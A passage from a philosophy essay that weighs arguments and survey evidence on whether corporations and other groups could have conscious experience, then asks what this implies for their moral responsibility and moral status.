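The postulate handles Block's organisms better than Putnam's condition does. If your brain as a whole has a higher Φ than any organism in it, you stay conscious and the organisms lose their experience. If a single organism somehow had a higher Φ than your brain, the rest of your brain could still form a separate system with its own experience. You would lose your experience only if such organisms took over so much of your brain that too little was left to form such a system.

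But the postulate makes your experience depend on what is going on around you. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate becomes more integrated than a human brain. The voters would then all lose consciousness, although they would keep filling in their ballots and saying that they were conscious. This would happen at an exact point, so one extra postal vote could cause it. Tononi and Koch accept such sudden changes within the brain. They predict that if we gradually weakened the 200 million fibres that connect its two halves, one mind would abruptly become two. But in that case the connections on which the person's experience depends change, whereas in the election nothing need change inside the voter's head. This fits badly with Tononi and Koch's starting point that an experience exists for itself, independently of anything external.

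### Kammerer's two conditions

Kammerer wants a principle that excludes the United States but not you and your tiny organisms. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, quotes it in full. It concerns a whole, W, with a functional property that would normally be enough to give W a certain conscious state. According to Kammerer, W doesn't have that state if one of its parts plays a role that meets two conditions:

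- (A) The part can play this role only if it has conscious mental states that represent W, such as beliefs about what W is doing or ought to do.
- (B) If no part of W played a role of this kind, W would lose the functional property, and would have no other property that was enough for the conscious state.

Kammerer's principle allows you to stay conscious because the organisms in your brain can do the work of neurons without thinking about you. It also allows antheads to have experience, because their insects know nothing about the animal they belong to. But people in a company constantly think about the company. In the factory example, the directors had to consider what the company had already accepted when they decided its position on R. If nobody there could do this, the company couldn't keep its commitments consistent. So even if keeping commitments consistent normally went with experience,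 the principle implies that it wouldn't in a company of this kind.

Schwitzgebel doubts that the principle excludes every actual group. He chose the United States as the most plausible example, but his main claim is that some actual group of people is probably conscious, and other groups may not meet Kammerer's conditions. Even the United States may not meet them. Schwitzgebel uses the name for something that includes the residents, their computers and perhaps the air between them, but not the land or unharvested crops. People who think about the United States may instead have in mind the government, the nation or the territory. Similarly, an employee who thinks about Intel may be thinking of a legal entity or a brand.

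Kammerer replied to an early version of this objection in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post. He said that if Americans were thinking about something quite different, it would be surprising that the thing Schwitzgebel describes behaves so coherently. He also said that he considers group consciousness possible but not actual, and that a complete theory might need several anti-nesting principles.

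Schwitzgebel next objects that the principle makes a group's experience depend on details of its members' motives. He imagines that Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds through which it sees a stretch of the Tonga Trench. On Monday, Leo doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out, but does his job as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he doesn't want the group to lose sight of the trench. His thought about the group is now arguably necessary for his work, so the principle implies that the group stops seeing the trench. On Thursday he feels better, and the group sees it again. The group processes the same information and behaves in the same way throughout the week.

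Kammerer could say that Leo's thought is never necessary, because someone else could do the same job without that thought. But then condition (A) might never apply. Kammerer's own theory allows that something could do everything a person does without being conscious, provided that smaller conscious beings inside it did the work. If nonconscious beings of this kind replaced all Americans, the country would function as before.

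In the comments, Kammerer instead says that the group's ability to see the trench depends on much more than Leo, including the machines around him and the fact that his job exists. Other people had to think about the group to arrange all this, so the group doesn't see the trench on any day. This avoids the flickering. It also makes the principle more useful for arguing that companies lack experience. The staff who applied Intel's rule about margins needed to think only about products and prices, but whoever introduced the rule was presumably thinking about Intel. But it also means that founding an organization deliberately could prevent it from ever having experience, while an identical one that arose by accident might have it.

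Finally, Schwitzgebel suspects that the principle is ad hoc. Kammerer defends it by saying that we should prefer simpler explanations, and so should attribute consciousness to something only if we can't explain its behaviour by the mental states of others. Schwitzgebel replies that we could in principle explain human behaviour by cells or molecules, so this reasoning would also threaten the attribution of consciousness to humans. Explanations that mention groups are also often simpler. For example, saying that an army landed at a certain beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital is much simpler than describing every soldier's motives.

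Kammerer accepts that this is a real problem and that his answer "is probably not as convincing as one could wish". His defence also has a gap, because it concerns when we should attribute experience to something, whereas his principle is about when the experience exists. At most, the defence supports the weaker conclusion drawn from the diplomat's statement, that such behaviour is poor evidence of experience.

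### Where a company's abilities come from

Chalmers suggests that a country's abilities come mostly from individual people. This suggestion allows conscious wholes to have conscious parts, so it is not an anti-nesting principle. In *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, Schwitzgebel (2014) thinks it depends on the principle that if a being is conscious because it has certain complex abilities, those abilities must come largely from the relations between its parts and not from what the parts can do individually. An anthead meets this condition, but the United States may not.

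The suggestion requires that the United States have no relevant ability that comes mainly from the relations between people. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be risky to assume this without good evidence. The suggestion also requires that no conscious being could get such abilities mainly from its parts. He considers this even less likely, given how much specialized systems in the brain seem to do by themselves.

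Companies have abilities that come from the relations between people, as the board in the factory example and Intel's rule about margins show. But the organization itself adds only fairly simple operations: it counts votes, compares them with earlier decisions or ranks products by margin. The abilities we associate more closely with experience, such as seeing what a rival's factory is like and understanding why it matters, still belong mostly to individuals. In a brain, by contrast, no specialized system can do most of what the whole animal does. Chalmers's suggestion therefore works better against companies than Schwitzgebel's replies imply, although it is a claim about how companies operate now, and a company could be organized differently.

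### How experiences might combine

Even if a company could have experience, we would still have to explain how that experience relates to what its employees feel. William James described the difficulty in 1890. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence and having each think hard about his word. However closely the men are crowded together, James says, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence.

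Philosophers call this the combination problem. It is best known as an objection to panpsychism, the view that even the basic components of matter have experience, because panpsychists have to explain how countless tiny experiences could make up one of ours. Tononi and Koch avoid the problem with the exclusion postulate. Kramer uses their theory to defend group experience but rejects the postulate, so he has to explain how people's experiences could make up a group's.

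Sam Coleman argues that points of view cannot combine into a larger one. On his account, things that combine continue to exist within the whole but change, as hydrogen and oxygen do in water, and the whole has new powers. Suppose that one person sees only red and another sees only blue. Their two points of view could not both continue to exist within a single one. Someone who saw red and blue side by side would have a third kind of experience, because each of the original two people sees one color and nothing else.

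Luke Roelofs replies that one experience can belong to two subjects at once. In isolation, two people may each experience their own colour as the only one there is. Connecting them in the right way changes how each colour appears, both to the whole and to its parts, so that neither person experiences their colour as the only one any more. This may be possible for the parts of a mind, but it seems doubtful for a company, because people who join one don't notice that their experiences have merged with those of their colleagues.

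Kramer says that an employee's experience can stay the same for the employee while its contribution to the group changes. But if a noise sounds one way to a soldier and another way to the platoon, it is hard to see why we should call this one shared experience rather than two.

Kramer expects a group's experience to depend on its tasks. A company would be conscious only while people were at work, and a group might lack any sense it didn't need. A platoon might see and hear in a single stream but have no sense of touch. If one soldier heard a loud noise and another didn't, the platoon would probably hear it, because it needs to respond to noises. This plausibly describes the information a platoon would use, but it doesn't solve the problem of how the soldiers' experiences could become one experience.

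In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs (2015) offers a more general defence. We readily accept that a whole has its physical properties because of its parts and the relations between them, and Roelofs argues that the same could be true of experience. In *Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?*, Roelofs adds that the relations which unify the experiences in one mind must also be able to hold between different minds, so you and I might be parts of a larger mind. *Putting our minds together* objects to what Roelofs calls Experience Inheritance, roughly the thesis that a whole has the experiences of its members.

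If this thesis is true, the shame of BP's employees could also be BP's, so critics of Stephanie Collins might answer that the shame belongs to the employees, but that wouldn't be enough. But the shoppers in a supermarket would then collectively share in each other's headaches, although they aren't an agent. A corporation would have experience only in the sense that almost any group of people does, and that experience would have nothing to do with the corporation's goals or decisions.

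In the comments on *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, Roelofs allows that a group's experience could be very different from its members'. Block's imaginary China, for example, is organized exactly like a human mind, in a way that has almost nothing to do with what its members are thinking. Roelofs expects real groups to be organized less like a human mind but to have experiences closer to those of their members.

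If Coleman's argument is sound, it gives a better reason than Putnam's for denying that conscious beings can combine. But it applies only if the group's experience is made up of its members' experiences. Schwitzgebel thinks the group's experience instead arises from people as ours arises from neurons. If so, no points of view have to merge, and employees' experiences affect the company only by influencing behaviour.

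### Which principles exclude corporations

The principles differ most clearly in what they imply about particular wholes. Putnam's condition concerns only pain, but this section applies it to experience in general. Schwitzgebel uses a car and its driver as an example of something that behaves intelligently only because there is a conscious being inside it. Leaving companies aside, most people would probably want the answer to be yes for the brain and the anthead and no for the car.

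| Could the whole be conscious? | A brain with tiny conscious beings as neurons | An anthead with conscious insects | A car and its driver | A typical company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's condition | No | No | Yes, since most of the car's parts feel nothing | No, if only people count as parts |
| Exclusion postulate | Yes, if it is more integrated than the beings | Yes, if it is more integrated than the insects | No | No |
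| Kammerer's principle | Yes | Yes | No, if the driver has to think about the car as a whole | Usually not |
| Chalmers's suggestion | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |

Kammerer's principle and Chalmers's suggestion both rule out consciousness in typical companies and give the expected answers in other cases. The exclusion postulate does nearly as well but has a serious drawback. It implies that the conscious insects in a conscious anthead would lose their experience, and that the voters in a large enough election might too.

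Chalmers's suggestion seems the most promising of these because it has a plausible rationale, whereas Kammerer's principle still looks ad hoc. If employees do nearly all of a company's perceiving and understanding, the company's behaviour gives us little reason to think that anyone besides them is conscious. This doesn't rule out corporate experience, so the case against it remains probabilistic.

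An automated firm whose programs felt nothing would have no conscious parts, so neither Putnam's condition nor Kammerer's principle would count against its being conscious. Chalmers's suggestion still might, if one or two very capable programs did most of the firm's work.

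## What intuitions and surveys show about group experience

Putnam and Kammerer looked for principles that would exclude group experience partly because they found it so hard to believe in. Many people find it obvious that a company feels nothing. Georg Theiner, whom List quotes, asks whether a group could have the collective equivalent of a headache, and says that by this test group minds seem implausible. List doesn't base his argument on such reactions, but he notes that his view seems to fit them and cites experiments by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz.

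Huebner replies that it is just as hard to imagine how neurons could feel anything, but this doesn't explain why companies in particular seem to lack feelings. That impression is evidence that they have none if people are responding to something that matters for experience, but it may not be if people are responding only to the lack of a face.

### What people accept about Acme

In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) present evidence that people intuitively attribute agency and responsibility to groups. Huebner describes an experiment in which Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres showed people animations of simple shapes. When several shapes seemed to move as a unit, almost everyone described what the group was trying to do, for example that the blue circles were trying to stop the green triangles. Huebner argues that such descriptions can be useful for prediction without being literally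 true.

In 2008, Knobe and Prinz published studies of whether people ascribe feelings to corporations as readily as beliefs and intentions. Sytsma and Machery report the ratings in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. Participants read ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed states such as beliefs and intentions, for example that Acme intends to release a new product in January, and received average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five ascribed states that philosophers usually associate with experience, such as great joy or excruciating pain, and received average ratings from 2.1 to 4.7.

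Knobe and Prinz then tried to find out why people are reluctant to ascribe feelings to corporations. They described a chair that a sorceress has given a mind, so that it thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when someone carries them out badly. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A chair is not much like a human body, so the lack of a humanlike body did not seem to explain Acme's low score. Knobe and Prinz suggested that people might instead be unwilling to ascribe feelings to anything composed of other agents, which would be an everyday version of an anti-nesting principle.

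But people also deny feelings to God, who has no such parts. In an overview for *Scientific American*, Knobe reports that researchers compared what people say about God with what they say about Google and found exactly the same pattern. Unlike the chair, neither God nor Google has a single body. Knobe adds that nobody has yet proposed one theory that explains all the results.

### The wording of the sentences

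In a further study, Knobe and Prinz compared being upset with feeling upset. People found it fairly natural to say that Acme was upset about a court's recent ruling (5.3) but not that it was "feeling upset" (1.9). They also accepted that Acme regretted its recent decision (6.1) but not that it was "feeling regret" (2.8). Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think a company can be upset but can't feel upset. This is very close to List's distinction between the functional side of a mental state and the experience.

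However, only the sentences without "feeling" include what Acme is upset about or what it regrets. Sytsma and Machery pointed this out, as did Adam Arico. Sytsma and Machery tested 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh with the extra phrase moved, so that Acme was now "feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" or simply "upset". The order of the ratings reversed, although neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

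Sytsma and Machery's sentences were no better matched than the original ones, since they again changed two things at once. But the two studies together contain all four combinations:

| | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Upset about the ruling | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Upset | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| Regret about the decision | 6.1 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
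| Regret | 3.2 (Sytsma and Machery) | 2.8 (Knobe and Prinz) |

In every row, the sentence with "feeling" has the lower rating. For "upset", the difference is 1.4 points with the extra phrase and 1.1 without it. The average difference is about 1.3 points for both "upset" and "regret". The extra phrase adds about 2 points in both cases. Averaging cancels out any difference in strictness between the two groups of participants. The missing phrase therefore probably explains much of Knobe and Prinz's result, but perhaps not all.

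This is only a rough comparison, and better-matched sentences don't confirm that "feeling" matters. Sytsma and Machery told another 48 students about a stockbroker who defines depression as a drop in activity after a bad event, which gives time to reflect on mistakes. He says that Acme is depressed in this sense because its departments have stopped work on their projects to review what went wrong. Half the students rated the statement that Acme "is depressed", with an average of 4.1, and the other half rated the statement that it "is feeling depressed", with an average of 4.0. The study had about a three in four chance of detecting a large effect. But the broker had redefined "depressed" as a business term, so students may have read "feeling depressed" as a business term too.

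Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, used a wider range of examples, including McDonald's, the FBI, a sorority and a battalion. He varied whether the sentence contained a word such as "feeling", whether it gave any context, and whether it was about a group or a named person. Including a word such as "feeling" made no reliable difference to how natural people rated the sentences. Context raised the ratings for groups, with or without such a word, but had no detectable effect on the ratings for individuals. For example, people found it more natural to say that the Giants felt proud after winning the Super Bowl than to say only that the Giants felt proud.

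Arico's results count against the idea that people use "feeling" to mark experience, but they don't show that people ascribe experiences to a company as readily as beliefs. One of his pairs compares a battalion "feeling excruciating pain" with one "in excruciating pain", and anything in excruciating pain feels it. Uriah Kriegel raised this problem with Arico, suggesting that the sentences without "feeling" might still ascribe experience, which would explain the similar ratings. The contrast between intending and being in pain doesn't depend on the word "feeling". When Sytsma and Machery repeated Knobe and Prinz's original ten sentences, those about states such as beliefs and intentions averaged 5.6 to 6.5, and those about experience averaged 1.6 to 4.0.

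### What companies can't do

Sytsma and Machery accept that people distinguish between these two lists of sentences, but they don't think the distinction has to be about experience. They asked 22 students to rate sentences about ordinary behaviour. Sentences about things companies do, such as suing a competitor or building a factory, averaged 6.2 to 6.7. Sentences about things only individuals do, such as eating a burrito or walking the dog, averaged 1.2 to 2.0. This gap was about as large as the one between beliefs and feelings, even though people don't need a concept of experience to see that a company can't eat a burrito.

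They suggest that people judge feelings in the same way. We associate joy with smiling and laughing, and depression with sleeping badly and losing one's appetite, none of which companies do. The students rated "Acme Corporation has insomnia" at 2.0 and "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" at 1.9, as we would expect if they thought of depression partly as a bodily condition.

The ratings within the list of experiences support this suggestion. The students found it much more natural to say that Acme was experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising (4.0) than that it was vividly imagining a purple square (1.6). Both sentences describe experiences, but companies do pursue internet advertising and have no obvious reason to imagine purple squares. If people were simply applying a rule that companies have no experience, both sentences should have sounded about equally weird.

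Knobe and Prinz argued that a company could have a state that works much like depression. They imagined a version of Microsoft in which a fall in cash flow makes every department stop and reflect. Sytsma and Machery reply that ordinary people have no reason to imagine Acme working like this. Even when the stockbroker described such a company, the students' average rating stayed near the middle of the scale. Sytsma and Machery take this as a sign that people associate depression more with concrete human symptoms than with an abstract pattern of causes and effects.

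A more recent study by Wu, Houlihan and colleagues uses appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how someone evaluates a situation, for example as a threat or as somebody else's fault, to examine whether and how people ascribe emotions to corporations. They randomly assign participants to scenarios, which are a more natural way to ask about a company's emotions than isolated sentences. But a company can assess a new law as a threat to its profits and change its plans without feeling fear. People who say the company fears the law may mean only that it has done this, so appraisals alone can't show whether they think it has experience.

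### Talk about a company as talk about its staff

All these interpretations assume that a sentence about Acme describes the corporation itself. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally understand such sentences distributively, as being about various members of the group, just as we usually take "the audience was alarmed" to be about people in the audience.

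If Phelan and colleagues are right, the surveys show less than they seem to about either feelings or agency. "Acme Corporation is feeling excruciating pain" may sound weird because we have no reason to think Acme's staff are in pain. In that case, someone who calls the sentence weird has not judged whether the company itself could be in pain. Similarly, someone who accepts that Acme believes its profits will rise may only think that its managers believe this. Knobe and Prinz's results would then not establish what Phelan and colleagues call the discontinuity view, that people attribute thoughts but not feelings to things without a biological body, such as companies and robots.

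The distributive reading also helps explain Arico's results. Once we know that the Giants have won the Super Bowl, we can easily picture the players feeling proud. On its own, "The Giants felt proud" gives us nothing to picture, whereas a named person can feel proud for many private reasons.

It works less well for some of the other sentences. Most employees of a large company don't know about or intend its January product launch, yet Knobe and Prinz's participants found it very natural to say that Acme intends one. The participants may have been thinking of a few executives. But people also say that a company is suing a competitor without thinking that any of its employees is suing anyone. Perhaps we think of the members when a sentence is about emotions and of the organization when it is about plans. If so, the studies compare people with the organization rather than two kinds of state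 in the same subject.

### Participants in Hong Kong

Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian had Block's nation of China in mind when they compared how readily people in the United States and Hong Kong ascribe feelings to groups and individuals. If an argument against functionalism depends on the intuition that a nation can't be conscious, it matters who shares that intuition. Participants in both places were more reluctant to ascribe feelings to groups than to individuals, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong. They conclude in their abstract on PhilArchive that the intuition is "to some extent, culturally specific".

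Earlier work by Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues on what makes something seem like a single entity gave Huebner, Bruno, and Sarkissian reason to expect this. Soyo_Kim (2025) reproduces their discussion of that work in *Huebner, Bruno, & Sarkissian (2010) What Does the Nation of China Think*. When people judged unity by the capacity to act, Western participants saw individuals as more unified than groups, but East Asian participants did not. Someone who already sees a company as one thing that acts may find it less strange to suppose that it feels.

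The Hong Kong sample weakens the comparison. According to Arico, the participants were students on English-language courses at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and they took the survey in English. People who are less sure what sounds odd in a language might rate everything more cautiously, which alone would shrink the difference between their ratings of groups and individuals. These students may also know Western ways of thinking unusually well, in which case the study would understate the cultural difference.

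Even a large cultural difference wouldn't show that companies have feelings, since one culture could be wrong. But it would be harder to justify requiring every theory to imply that companies lack feelings. List sensibly leaves companies out of the clear cases he uses to test bridge principles.

### How much the intuition counts

One can make a reasonable case for trusting the intuition. People ascribe goals to coloured circles and minds to enchanted chairs, so they are hardly prejudiced against unusual minds. Their refusal to say that a company is in pain therefore counts for more than it would if they refused to ascribe anything to groups. We rely on much the same judgement when we say that dogs feel pain, and few of us would give that up for a theory. Someone who rejected all such intuitions would have very little left for testing theories of consciousness.

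But the refusal is evidence only if people would react differently to a company that did have feelings. Arico, Nichols and two co-authors found in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* that people ascribed conscious states only to things that typically have simple features such as eyes, distinctive motion or interaction with their surroundings. People also took longer to deny conscious states to things with these features, as though they first had to overcome an inclination to say yes. A company would lack eyes and animal-like motion even if it had experiences.

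A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose we start out undecided about whether companies feel anything. Suppose also that people would deny feeling to 95% of companies without experience and, because they respond to eyes and movement, to 90% of companies with it. These figures are invented. The probability that a company feels nothing, given that people say so, is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51,

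so their denial raises it only from 50% to about 51%. For dogs and tables the cues are much more useful, because in the cases where we have other grounds for attributing experience, such as a similar brain, eyes and animal movement are usually present as well. We have no such independent check for companies.

A defender could answer that a body is more than a superficial cue. If Seth and others are right that experience depends on a living body, people who deny feelings to companies because companies have no body are right for roughly the right reason. But the conclusion would then rest on the theory rather than on people's intuitions, and the theory would need evidence. Most people also readily ascribe feelings to an enchanted chair, which suggests that they don't require a living body.

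It is also unclear whether the participants were thinking about experience in Nagel's sense. Sytsma and Machery point out that this concept is technical, and that philosophers have mostly assumed, without testing, that ordinary people share it. They recommend comparing a human with a simple robot that performs the same task, such as one in which a person would see red or feel pain, because the two differ much less in behaviour than a human and a company do. This problem affects Leffler's common-sense judgements less, since they concern how we may treat companies rather than what companies feel.

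The intuition that companies feel nothing therefore deserves some weight, but not much. It would deserve more if people kept it even when the usual cues suggested experience. Researchers could test this with Schwitzgebel's antheads, by describing an anthead and a company that process information in the same way and differ only in that the anthead has a single furry body and a face. If people regarded the anthead as conscious, as Schwitzgebel expects, but not the company, the body and face would probably explain the difference. If they denied experience to both once they learned about the insects inside the anthead, this would suggest that people do reject the idea of conscious beings made of other conscious beings, though it would not show that they were right.

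## Consequences for responsibility and moral status

People who find it obvious that a company feels nothing still blame companies and want courts to fine them, but few worry about wronging a company when they stop buying from it. The first reaction concerns whether something without experience can be a moral agent, a being we can hold responsible for what it does. The second concerns whether it can be a moral patient, a being whose own interests we have to take into account. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. If companies are responsible for what they do but we owe them nothing for their own sake, they are moral agents but not moral patients.

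### Kantian standards for companies

Kant based morality on reason rather than feeling, so his ethics is a natural place to look for responsibility without experience. In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), Kendy Hess argues that firms can meet three increasingly demanding versions of Kant's requirements without consciousness.

On the least demanding version, an agent must act on principles that everyone could act on, and must treat people as ends and never merely as means. A lender that hides its fees fails both requirements. If every lender hid them, borrowers would stop trusting stated prices and hiding fees would no longer work. The lender also uses its customers in a way they haven't agreed to. A company can adopt a policy against hidden fees and check its products for them, and neither seems to require experience.

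A stricter version requires the agent to give itself these principles, treat its own "humanity" as an end and act out of respect for the moral law. Kant uses "humanity" to mean roughly the ability to set ends by reasoning, not membership of a species. A lender that discloses its fees only because a regulator requires it wouldn't meet this standard. The lender would have to adopt the policy as its own and keep it because the policy is right.

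The strictest version also requires empathy, to whatever extent empathy is necessary for morality. Hess answers that a company can draw on information and insights that empathy generates. For example, an employee who has spent time with a bereaved family can tell the board what the family needs, and the board can act on it.

Somebody still has to feel the empathy, so Hess's answer shows at most that a company doesn't need experience of its own. That is enough for holding BP responsible, but it doesn't extend to a self-driving car, which has no employees to feel empathy on its behalf.

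Respect for the moral law is also a problem, because Kant describes it as a feeling, though one that reason produces in us. But he thought that a being without our inclinations would follow the law without this feeling, so the feeling is probably not essential to moral agency. The relevant test for a company is whether it gives up profit when profit conflicts with its principles, even when nobody outside would find out.

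### Guilt without the feeling

Many philosophers think that a responsible agent must be capable of guilt, because when we hold people responsible we expect them to hold themselves responsible too. Björnsson and Hess accept this requirement for the sake of argument. LeBar (2019) emphasizes that, on their view, the company itself must have the relevant capacities, so its employees' shame doesn't count.

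Their claim is conditional. If functional states can give a company everything that rational agency requires of beliefs and desires, then functional states can also give it everything that moral agency requires of guilt and indignation. They call such states "moral equivalents" and leave open whether the company's guilt would be real guilt. In outline, they associate guilt with

- a belief that one is to blame for something bad, because of ill will or a lack of proper regard for others;
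- attention to the fact that one is to blame;
- sadness and regret, with a readiness to submit to others;
- a disposition to express regret, accept harsh treatment and compensate the victims;
- a disposition to change one's ways;
- a sense that these reactions are appropriate, where the reactions are at least partly not strategic.

The list for indignation is similar, except that the belief is about someone else and the response is aggressive. Indignation also tends to subside when the offender shows guilt and a willingness to change. A company might treat a supplier this way by publicly ending a contract over a safety violation and returning once the supplier had reformed.

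BP's conduct after the Deepwater Horizon accident matches several items on the list for guilt, but like its apology, it may have been purely strategic. To test this, we would have to look at cases in which remorse was expensive and nobody was demanding it. For example, does the company report a dangerous mistake that no regulator would have discovered? Does it keep funding its safety department after press coverage fades? These questions are hard to answer, but much easier than whether BP feels anything.

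Björnsson and Hess also argue that companies are free enough to be responsible. They rely on compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, provided that it comes from the agent's own commitments and responds to reasons. Employees influence everything a company does without making it any less responsible, just as your neurons do with you. A company's procedures can also produce a result that none of its directors would choose. Subordinates prepare the board's proposals, so directors who care about the environment may approve a harmful plan because they never saw the cleaner options.

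Critics can reply that the feeling is what we want from a wrongdoer. Suppose two drivers each run over a neighbour's dog. Both apologize, pay, and drive more carefully afterwards, but one feels nothing. Most of us would think this driver hadn't fully taken in what he had done. Baddorf objects to corporate accountability on similar grounds, since he thinks the aim of anger is to make offenders feel what their victims felt.

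Björnsson and Hess could answer that we distrust the unfeeling driver because people who feel no remorse often reoffend. If we were certain he wouldn't reoffend, only his distress would be missing, and it isn't obvious why responsibility would require it. This is a good reply if responsibility means having obligations and answering for them, but it is less convincing as an account of what victims want. They also acknowledge that some readers will treat their conclusion as a reason to reject a functionalist view of moral agency.

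### Moral agency with no consciousness anywhere

Since companies have conscious members, one could still claim that moral agency depends on consciousness somewhere. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, tries to avoid this problem by imagining a robot that philosophers and engineers can give any capacity except consciousness. She asks whether the robot could be a moral agent, which is a different question from whether conscious people sometimes act morally without thinking about it.

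Semler goes through four capacities that moral agency seems to require:

- Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. There is nothing it is like to believe that Switzerland is a country, or to want a marker so that you can write on a whiteboard.
- Moral concepts, such as pain and wrongness, have to be usable in sophisticated ways. When we think about other people's pain, we use a concept that doesn't depend on feeling it ourselves.
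- Responsiveness to moral reasons means noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason and deciding accordingly. If the quick way home would injure a bystander, a responsive agent counts this against taking it.
- Moral understanding includes being able to explain in your own words why something is wrong and to apply the explanation to a similar case.

She argues that an agent could have each of these without experience. She grants that feelings often help people act well, but notes that they can also mislead us, for example when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do the right thing.

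Raffaele Rodogno thinks we can't grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind person with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw, but he thinks she can't grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler replies that the blind person surely still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue makes people feel calm.

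Carissa Véliz's objection is harder to answer. She accepts that we can sympathize with others without having felt every kind of pain, but thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler points out that people who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters morally, and that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine its suffering. But the people in both examples have feelings of their own. Semler admits this, and says her claim is partly speculative because nothing that exists today understands morality without being conscious. She thinks her opponents should explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without having felt any.

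A supporter of Véliz could argue that a being that had never felt anything could observe that animals avoid pain, but might have no way of seeing why pain is bad for them and not just something they are built to avoid. Semler could say that the being would learn this from us, as children learn much of their morality from adults. But children have already felt pain by the time we explain that hurting people is wrong, and we don't know whether the explanation would mean the same to a listener who never had.

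Semler also describes a zombie that harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She doubts that its lack of feeling is enough to excuse it. That seems right about the zombie, but the example, like that of the zombie engineer at Intel, doesn't show that an actual machine could do the same. As Semler says, her argument won't persuade philosophers such as P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker, whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central role.

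She leaves open whether companies are moral agents. She claims only that if they aren't, their lack of consciousness isn't the reason. If she is right, the automated firm that sells washing-machine parts could be to blame for selling a dangerous part, provided its programs could recognize the danger as a reason not to sell.

### Reasons to hold a company responsible

List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility don't include experience. In their view, an agent is responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can make judgements about the options and controls which one it takes. A board that can vote on whether a practice is wrong, and whose staff will carry out its decision, meets these conditions.

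They also give a practical reason for holding companies responsible. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, but the courts convicted nobody. If we could blame only individuals, an organization could divide its work so that no one was sufficiently at fault when something terrible happened.

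The lack of experience does make a difference to punishment. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is often said to have complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. A fine can still deter a company, because companies respond to costs, and it can pay for compensation. But if the purpose of punishment is to make the wrongdoer suffer, we can't punish a company that feels nothing. Only its employees and shareholders can suffer, and many of them did nothing wrong. Semler similarly argues that praising an unconscious agent to make it happy would be out of place, though the agent could still deserve praise.

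### Accountable, but without rights of their own

List and Pettit hold that a company can itself be responsible for what it does, but that it should have only rights that benefit people. A company's right to own property, for instance, protects its shareholders and lets its customers and lenders rely on its promises. On their view, if this right stopped benefiting anyone, we could abolish it without wronging the company.

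List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) took it as a working assumption, without arguing for it, that companies lack whatever makes human beings distinctively valuable, such as the right sort of sentience. List later supplied an argument by making a case against group consciousness. If there is nothing it is like to be a company, nothing can feel good or bad to it, and List infers that it has no claim to the stronger moral status that people have. Hess reached a similar conclusion in 2013. She thinks that rights protect us because we are vulnerable to experiences such as hunger and humiliation, and that companies are not vulnerable to such experiences.

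List's view allows companies a tiny amount of experience, so they might have a correspondingly tiny moral claim on us. He would presumably say this claim is too small to affect any practical decision.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government may not restrict what corporations spend independently on political speech. The case involved a non-profit corporation that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. If companies have only derivative rights, a company can't object on its own behalf to a law that restricts its speech, and we should ask whether corporate political spending is good for people.

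However, the majority described corporations as associations of citizens and emphasized the public's interest in hearing what they say. Both reasons are about people, so the majority didn't need to assume that corporations have interests of their own. Critics can also appeal to people's interests, arguing that shareholders never agreed to the message or that business wealth drowns out ordinary voters. The lack of corporate experience therefore removes one possible argument for the ruling, but it doesn't show that the ruling was wrong.

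### Silver's challenge

Silver thinks the view that companies are fully responsible but have only derivative rights is unstable. He considers five accounts of what gives something moral status and argues that anyone who accepts corporate agency should conclude that companies have moral status on all five.

The most generous account of moral status comes from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who held that anything with a good of its own deserves some respect, including plants and microbes. Companies seem to qualify because they can do well or badly. One might object that a company's success is good only for its members. Silver replies that an investment could pay off after every current shareholder, employee and customer has gone, benefiting the company but none of them. But it would presumably benefit the new shareholders. Taylor also excluded machines, arguing that their purposes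 come from the people who make them, and a critic could say the same about companies. Without this restriction, it is hard to see why a thermostat with a target temperature wouldn't deserve some respect too.

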